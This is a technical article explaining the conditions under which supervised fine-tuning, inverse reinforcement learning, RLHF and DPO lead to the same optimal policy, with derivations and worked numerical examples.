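# Do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF reach the same optimal policy? The equivalence claims and their assumptions

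## The two training routes and three claims that they agree

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model at that point may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a model that answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good answers and train the model to give them high probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of two answers is better, fit a second model to score answers as those people would, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

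Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF look very different, and RLHF costs far more. But researchers have proved that, under stated assumptions, they can produce exactly the same model. Whether they do depends almost entirely on those assumptions and on which data each procedure gets.

RLHF as practised includes SFT. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four stages of RLHF: SFT, preference data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The dispute is over what the last two stages add.

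### Policies and demonstrations

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a completion, the whole text that a model returns. A policy $\pi$ gives each prompt a probability distribution over completions, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$. A language model is a policy because the probabilities of its tokens multiply:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. SFT takes a dataset $D_{\text{demo}}$ of prompts with demonstrated completions and minimises

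$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

A demonstrated completion with probability 0.5 under the policy contributes 0.69 to this average, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. Minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the policy that makes the observed data most probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, the older practice of copying an expert's actions with no reward signal.

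### Comparisons, rewards and the KL penalty

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there may be no single correct answer to write. A preference dataset $D_{\text{pref}}$ therefore holds triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the completion a rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

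Getting from choices to scores takes a theory of how people choose. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, posits a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and makes each choice depend on the gap in reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two completions with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better completion a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the reward of every completion for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. The model is also an idealisation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) warn in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that raters with different tastes can, taken together, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward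 function can reproduce.

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, again by maximum likelihood:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They often start from the same checkpoint they use for the policy, so the two networks at first differ almost only in the last layer.

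Reinforcement learning then holds the fitted reward $\hat r$ fixed and looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring completion, which might be unlike anything the raters judged. The policy that maximises $J$ is called the soft-optimal policy.

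Suppose a prompt has two possible completions, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy then scores $J=0.5$. Always giving the better completion scores only $1-0.69=0.31$. The optimal policy gives the better completion 73% of the time and scores 0.62. This optimum has a closed-form formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses to derive DPO, a method that fits the policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

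Now suppose the reference policy gives the better completion a probability of only 10 per cent. The soft-optimal policy raises that to 23 per cent, so it still favours the worse one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases an objection on cases like this. It counts DPO and RLHF as equivalent only where the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred completion first. This is a stronger requirement than agreement, because two training procedures can reach the same policy even if that policy favours the worse completion.

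### Forward and reverse KL

For distributions $p$ and $q$ over completions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. If $p$ is the target and $q$ is the policy in training, the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, averages over samples from the target, and the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, averages over samples from the policy. Suppose people return a greeting with "Hello" 49 per cent of the time, "Hi" 49 per cent and the mistyped "Hlelo" 2 per cent, and suppose only two policies are available.

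| | "Hello" | "Hi" | "Hlelo" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow policy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy because it heavily penalises the narrow one for almost never producing "Hi", which makes up half of the target. Reverse KL favours the narrow policy because the broad one produces a typing error a third of the time.

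Maximum likelihood belongs with forward KL. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log\pi(y)].$$

The first term does not involve the policy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. In the greeting example, that loss is 1.10 for the broad policy and 2.02 for the narrow one. Subtracting 0.78, the entropy of the target, gives the forward divergences in the table. SFT therefore picks the available policy nearest to the data in forward KL, which is called a projection. Swamy and colleagues also describe reward fitting as a forward KL projection, from the observed choices onto the choice probabilities that the candidate rewards imply. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the reverse KL. Lambert shows that maximising $J$ amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$, the soft-optimal policy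 among all conceivable ones.

The best policy under forward KL can differ from the best under reverse KL only when the target is not among the candidate policies. If the greeting example had included the target as a candidate, it would have been the best policy under both, since both divergences are zero there.

### What a model can express

A function class is the set of all functions an architecture can represent as its weights vary. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses a simple, common class in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and completion. Each setting of the weights gives one reward function with its own soft-optimal policy, so the reward class also defines a policy class.

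A class is realizable if it contains the true function and misspecified if it does not. For example, if a reward class's only feature is length and raters prefer answers of about 100 words, the class is misspecified, because a reward proportional to length cannot peak at 100. Collecting more comparisons would not help. Large networks are far more flexible than this, and Yang and colleagues assume only approximate realizability. They expect the error to be small for networks with more parameters than necessary, but they do not measure it.

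### Three claims under one name

"SFT and RLHF are equivalent" can mean at least three things, and a proof of one need not support the others.

Claim A is that two ways of training on the same preference data give the same policy. A developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, or fit a reward model to them and then optimise the policy against it. For the claim to hold, both optimisations must reach their exact optimum. The reward class and the policy class must also match, meaning that every reward has its soft-optimal policy in the policy class and every policy is soft-optimal for some reward in the reward class. Swamy and colleagues proved versions of the claim in 2025, with an added realizability assumption when there is a reference policy. The direct method is supervised learning, but it is not SFT in the ordinary sense because it uses no demonstrations.

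Claim B is that SFT on a set of demonstrations gives the same policy as inferring a reward from those demonstrations and then optimising it. Neither route uses comparisons between answers. The claim requires the reward learner to judge each candidate reward by how probable that reward's soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations, and to search a reward class that matches the policy class. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of this claim. They prove that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a technique for inferring rewards from expert behaviour, and conclude that SFT produces an implicit reward for every token along with the policy.

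Under Claim C, SFT on demonstrations and RLHF on preferences agree when both datasets come from the same underlying reward. The claim requires demonstrators to sample their completions from the soft-optimal policy for the reward that drives the raters' choices, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy. It also requires enough data and rich enough classes to recover that policy. Of the three claims, this one has the most demanding assumptions, and it is the one that bears on whether a developer could collect demonstrations instead of comparisons.

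The two-completion prompt shows how easily the agreement between SFT and RLHF can fail. If demonstrators write the better completion 73 per cent of the time, and raters with a reward gap of 1 prefer it 73 per cent of the time, both methods end at 73 to 27. If the demonstrators instead do their best and write the better completion every time, SFT ends at 100 to 0, while RLHF stays at 73 to 27.

Lambert's derivation uses one symbol, $\pi^*$, for the target of both kinds of training, but Lambert notes that it stands for the data distribution in SFT and for the reward-optimal policy in reinforcement learning. Claim C asserts that these are the same distribution. One reason to doubt this comes from an example by Rafailov and colleagues, a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that faithfully imitated human text would repeat the misconception in half of its answers, which no developer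 wants. Raters who checked the facts would mark those answers down, so the text and the ratings would not reflect the same reward.

### Why agreement would be a puzzle

If both routes reach the same policy, reinforcement learning needs some other justification, because it takes a lot of compute. Rafailov and colleagues note that it requires training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout training. Lambert quotes figures for Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Its SFT stage tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which adds up to about 37,000 GPU-hours. A later extension of its reinforcement learning ran on 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The rewards in that run came from programs that checked answers, not from a model of human preferences, so it is only a rough guide to how much compute RLHF needs.

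Developers use reinforcement learning anyway because it keeps producing better models. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online training beats offline training. Online training scores fresh completions sampled from the model, while offline training uses a fixed dataset.

What makes this strange is a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot hold more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

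$$X\to Y\to Z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let $X$ be what the raters really value, $Y$ the preference data together with the base model, and $Z$ the reward model that developers make from them. A thousand comparisons carry at most a thousand bits about the raters, one for each choice, beyond whatever the base model already contained. The reward model cannot add to that. It may go on to label a million fresh completions, and the million labels still carry no more than the original thousand bits.

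Sampling does not help either, as Swamy and colleagues stress, because it creates no new human preferences. In principle, one could calculate the soft-optimal policy from the reward model without sampling at all. Direct fitting uses the raters' choices themselves, so it is hard to see how going through a reward model, which loses some of the information in those choices, could do better.

The inequality measures information but ignores the work needed to extract it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product is hard. Similarly, a reward model might put the raters' choices into a form that a learner with limited data and computing time can use. The argument also assumes that the reward model and the policy are trained on the same comparisons. The strongest reward models often train on a wider range of data than direct methods get,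 and using a reward model trained on extra comparisons can give better results without contradicting the inequality.

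## Inverse reinforcement learning: imitation as the search for a reward, 2000 to 2016

Claim B, that imitation and reward inference lead to the same policy, is older than language models. It came from robotics and control, where researchers wanted machines to learn tasks such as driving from people who could do them but could not write down a formula for doing them well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain those people's behaviour.

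The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner takes an action in its current state and moves to a next state that depends on both, and sometimes on chance. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Text generation is an especially simple case. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. A trajectory is a completion.

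### Short rewards and long policies

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward from observed behaviour. It is possible to imitate an expert without recovering a reward, but Ng and Russell wanted one because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

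A reward can describe driving more compactly than a policy and still apply when the roads change. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studied taxi drivers using a model of the roads around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. A policy for this network has to give a turn at every segment for every destination. The reward needed little more than one weight for each of 22 features of a route, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and the same weights served for every destination. If a bridge closes, many of the policy's turns become wrong, but a route planner can use the same weights to work out new ones.

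This argument is about how many examples a learner needs. A learner with unlimited demonstrations of every trip could copy the turns and would gain nothing from the short description. Swamy and colleagues revived the argument for language models in 2025.

Observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward never changes which policy is optimal. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that the expert never visited, where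 there are no demonstrations to distinguish them.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform about as well as the expert without resolving the ambiguity about the true reward. It assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(\zeta)=\theta^\top f(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is a trajectory. The expected reward is then $\theta^\top\mathbb{E}[f(\zeta)]$, so a learner whose average features match the expert's gets the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But many different policies can have the same average features, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

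### Probability as the exponential of reward

Ziebart and colleagues chose with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions that fit the known averages, take the most uncertain one. When transitions are deterministic, that distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{r_\theta(\zeta')}.$$

Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory 2.7 times as likely. Experts may therefore make mistakes, but they seldom make ones that lose much reward. A reward of zero no longer fits every behavior, because it now implies that people drive at random.

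The weights come from maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[r_\theta(\zeta)]-\log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating the second term gives

$$\nabla\log Z(\theta)=\sum_\zeta\frac{e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}\nabla r_\theta(\zeta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\nabla r_\theta(\zeta)],$$

and so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla r_\theta(\zeta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\nabla r_\theta(\zeta)].$$

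Each update raises the reward for the demonstrators' behavior and lowers it for the current model's behavior, until the two averages agree. The second average makes IRL computationally demanding, because every change to the reward requires a new soft-optimal policy.

Suppose there are three routes to the airport. Route A has no left turns, and routes B and C have one each. Drivers take route A 60 per cent of the time, route B 30 per cent and route C 10 per cent.

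| Route | Left turns | Drivers | IRL, reward depends on left turns only | IRL, a free reward for each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first reward has a single weight, on left turns. At a weight of zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so it averages 0.67 left turns per trip, compared with 0.40 in the data. The gradient is $-0.27$, so the weight falls until it settles at $-1.10$. The model's average number of left turns now matches the data, but routes B and C have equal probability because this reward is the same for both.

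If each route has its own free reward, the gradient for a route is its share in the data minus its share under the model. The gradient vanishes for every route only when the model reproduces the drivers' distribution. The fitted rewards are the logarithms of the shares, $-0.51$, $-1.20$ and $-2.30$, plus any shared constant. Direct imitation of the same trips, with the SFT loss and an unrestricted policy, also ends at 60, 30 and 10 percent, which is claim B in its simplest form.

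If no driver ever took route C, its reward would have to fall to minus infinity, so no finite reward would be optimal. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) avoids this by assuming that every action has nonzero probability.

With a reward based only on left turns, IRL gives 60, 20 and 20, while an imitator free to choose any distribution gives 60, 30 and 10. If the imitator is also restricted to distributions proportional to $e^{\theta\times\text{left turns}}$, it maximises the same function $L$ over the same weight and also gives 60, 20 and 20. The two methods can therefore agree on a wrong answer, because their agreement depends on choosing from the same class of distributions, whether or not that class contains the true distribution.

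The reward does not have to be linear. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, derived the same gradient for general parameterised rewards, including neural networks. For linear rewards, they also proved that maximum likelihood and maximum entropy are dual problems with equal optimal values. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, proved that their algorithm reaches the optimum for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, but their bound on the number of steps grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

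On the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from origin and destination. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79 per cent of its distance, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The other models they tested were also reward-based, so the experiment supports the exponential model but doesn't compare it with plain imitation.

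### From whole trajectories to single actions

The exponential formula assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, but a policy chooses one action at a time. With deterministic transitions the two fit together exactly. Define the soft value of a state by working backwards from the end, where it is zero:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+V(s')},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{\,r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. Multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory and every intermediate $V$ cancels, leaving $e^{r(\zeta)-V(s_0)}$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Since $V(s_0)=\log Z$, this is the maximum-entropy formula again. The policy is also the soft-optimal policy of the previous section, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, because a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant.

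The looking ahead affects how traffic is split, as an example from Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper shows. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share a first road. A model that scores each first road only by its best continuation splits the traffic evenly between the two roads, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The soft value of the shared road is $\log 2$ because two routes continue from it, so it gets two thirds of the traffic and each route gets a third.

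This correspondence fails when the outcomes of actions are random. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The approximation in the 2008 paper weights each action by the average of its exponentiated reward, which is 2.72 for the safe action and 4.19 for the gamble. The model therefore gambles 61 per cent of the time, although both actions have the same average reward. The 2010 paper replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices. With this change, the two actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer note that the two versions coincide when transitions are deterministic. The simpler 2008 version is therefore enough for text generation, where appending the chosen token involves no randomness.

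The reward is also less ambiguous than before. In the deterministic case, only a completion's total reward affects its probability, so knowing the demonstrators' full distribution determines that total up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons leave the same constant undetermined.

### The regulariser chooses the distance

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from inferring a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it. They describe a policy $\pi$ by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. They use costs $c$, which are negated rewards, and add a regulariser $\psi(c)$, a convex penalty that is larger for some cost functions than others.

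Their central result is

$$\mathrm{RL}\circ\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}),$$

$$\psi^*(d)=\sup_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $H$ is causal entropy. The left side is the two-stage procedure. The right side contains no inferred reward. It is a search for a high-entropy policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where $\psi^*$ defines closeness.

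The proof turns on a game between two players. One chooses a policy to minimise, and the other a cost to maximise, the quantity

$$-H(\pi)-\psi(c)+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)c(s,a).$$

This objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the game has a saddle point and the order of play doesn't matter. IRL finds the cost at that point, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. If the cost player instead responds to each policy, the last two terms become $\psi^*$, and the optimal policy is the same.

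A constant regulariser favours no cost function over another. If the learner visits any state-action pair more or less often than the expert does, some cost function makes the learner's expected cost exceed the expert's by an arbitrarily large amount. The learner can avoid this only by matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Direct imitation reaches the same result with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, restates the exchange of minimum and maximum for this unrestricted class.

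Restricting the cost functions to a class corresponds to using a regulariser that is zero inside the class and infinite outside it. The distance between the learner and the expert is then the largest gap in their average cost under any function in the class. For weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most 1, this is the Euclidean distance between the learner's average features and the expert's. If the weights can be of any size, the averages must match exactly. In both cases, differences that leave those averages unchanged are not penalised, as with routes B and C. Ho and Ermon noted that such methods fail to imitate the expert when the class contains no cost function that explains the expert well. This is the first point in this history where whether learning through a reward and copying directly give the same result depends on the function class.

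But exact matching is a poor goal when data are limited. A sample of trajectories misses most states and actions in a large environment, and a policy that matched the sample perfectly would avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore designed a regulariser that permits any negative cost function but adapts its penalty to the expert's data. With this regulariser, the distance between the learner's and expert's state-action distributions becomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, uses the classifier's output as the cost, improves the policy by reinforcement learning, and repeats.

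They tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while direct imitation never passed 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On a task of reaching for a target, direct imitation needed fewer demonstrations. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the two methods minimise different distances. Those distances share an optimum when the learner can match the expert exactly, which small networks trained on a few trajectories do not do. The new algorithm also needed about as much simulator interaction as it had taken to train the experts on the true reward.

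### Errors that build up, and text that stays written

The classical explanation for such gaps is that mistakes compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states an expert visits. One error can take the learner to a state absent from the demonstrations, where it may keep erring until the end. An early error can therefore lead to nearly $T$ errors over $T$ steps, so the worst-case total grows as $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$.

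Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen that is close to text generation. A model learns to predict each output in a sequence from the correct previous output, but then has to predict from its own previous output instead. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the model always received the correct previous output.

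Their remedy, DAgger, has the learner act, records what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches, and trains the learner on those actions. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in those states, and let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. Interaction helps when $u$ is small, as it is when an expert can recover quickly. For example, a driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back within seconds.

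A language model that can only append tokens cannot go back in that sense, because a wrong token stays in the state and no later action returns the model to the text the expert would have written. It can sometimes correct the error in later text. If a model has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a demonstrator taking over could add that this is wrong and that the capital is Canberra. The mistake then adds one sentence, so $u$ is small and the classical argument still applies. Polished demonstrations contain few such corrections, so training only on them gives a model little practice at correcting mistakes.

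The answer also depends on how cost is defined. If the cost is disagreement with the expert's next token given the text so far, $u$ is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over. But this cost measures fidelity to the expert, and a reader may care only whether the finished answer is right.

Like DAgger, RLHF trains the model on text that the model itself began, but it supplies a score for the result instead of the expert's next token. Compounding errors cannot refute claim B, because the claim concerns exact optima, where $\epsilon$ is zero and there are no errors to compound. They matter for imperfect models, but even there the case for interaction is weaker when a mistake cannot be repaired. If the task allows only a one-word answer and that word is wrong, an expert who takes over can do nothing. In a long proof that must stand as written, a false third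 line can spoil everything after it. In that case $u$ is of order $T$, and the guarantee for interactive training is no better than the guarantee for copying.

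## The closed-form optimum and the language model as its own reward model, 2023

The soft-optimal policy in RLHF has the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL, multiplied by the probability under the reference policy. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and derived DPO from the result.

### From reward to policy

Fix a prompt $x$ and write out the KL divergence. The RLHF objective for that prompt is

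$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all completions. Dividing the denominator by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, turns it into a proper distribution:

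$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the old denominator with $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Suppose the prompt is "Is the Moon a planet?", there are three possible completions, and $\beta=1$.

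| Completion | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| "No" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| "No, it is a satellite" | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z=2.793$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the last column. The optimal policy scores $J=\log Z=1.027$, compared with 0.700 for the reference policy and 0.391 for a policy that always gives the best answer. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is so weak that the optimal policy gives the best answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

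The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite work on robot control from 2007 among its sources. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ completions of 100 tokens.

### From policy back to reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

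$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Its values for the three answers about the Moon are $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$, and adding $\log Z=1.027$ to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The normalizer $Z$ is the same for every completion of a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the completion. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. For example, adding 10 to every reward multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{10/\beta}$, so the factors cancel.

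Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of a policy, the one for which $Z=1$. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by a constant $c$, one policy would give every completion $e^{c/\beta}$ times the probability that the other gives it. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so $c$ must be zero and the two rewards are the same. Policies therefore correspond one to one with sets of equivalent rewards. The proof requires the reference policy to give every completion a nonzero probability, because no finite reward can raise a probability of zero.

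The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this correspondence. But the implicit reward measures how much a completion's log-probability has changed from the reference policy, so the reference policy's implicit reward is zero for every completion, good or bad.

### Fitting the policy to comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

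$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Computing this loss requires four probabilities for each comparison and no sampling. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights each comparison by how badly the implicit rewards rank the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when all implicit rewards are zero, and about 0.05 once the chosen completion leads by 3. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

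In the Moon example, raters prefer "No" to "Yes" with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, the longer answer to "No" with the same probability, and the longer answer to "Yes" with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$. Given unlimited comparisons of each pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards reproduce these three numbers. That requires

$$\frac{\pi(\text{No})}{\pi(\text{Yes})}=\frac{0.3}{0.5}\,e=1.631,\qquad \frac{\pi(\text{longer})}{\pi(\text{No})}=\frac{0.2}{0.3}\,e=1.812.$$

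The longer answer must therefore be $1.631\times1.812=2.956$ times as probable as "Yes", which also matches the third preference. Since the probabilities sum to 1, "Yes" gets $1/(1+1.631+2.956)=0.179$, the longer answer gets 0.529, and the remaining answer gets 0.292. RLHF reaches this same policy through the reward.

"No" beats "Yes" in 73 per cent of comparisons, but its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292 because the longer answer gains so much. Developers often see the probability of chosen completions fall during DPO training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that some decline is unavoidable because the implicit reward, averaged over samples from the reference policy, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is negative whenever $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example the average is $-0.327$. When the reference policy was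 made by running SFT on the chosen completions, as it often is, the decline falls on those completions.

### What the agreement needs

This is the first form of claim A. It assumes that the policy can assign any probability to each completion, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data determine every difference in reward between completions, and that both routes reach their exact optimum.

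In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the first assumption as a tabular class, which treats the model as if it stored a separate number for each prompt-completion pair. A network shares its weights across completions, and the argument no longer applies if the network cannot represent $\pi^*$.

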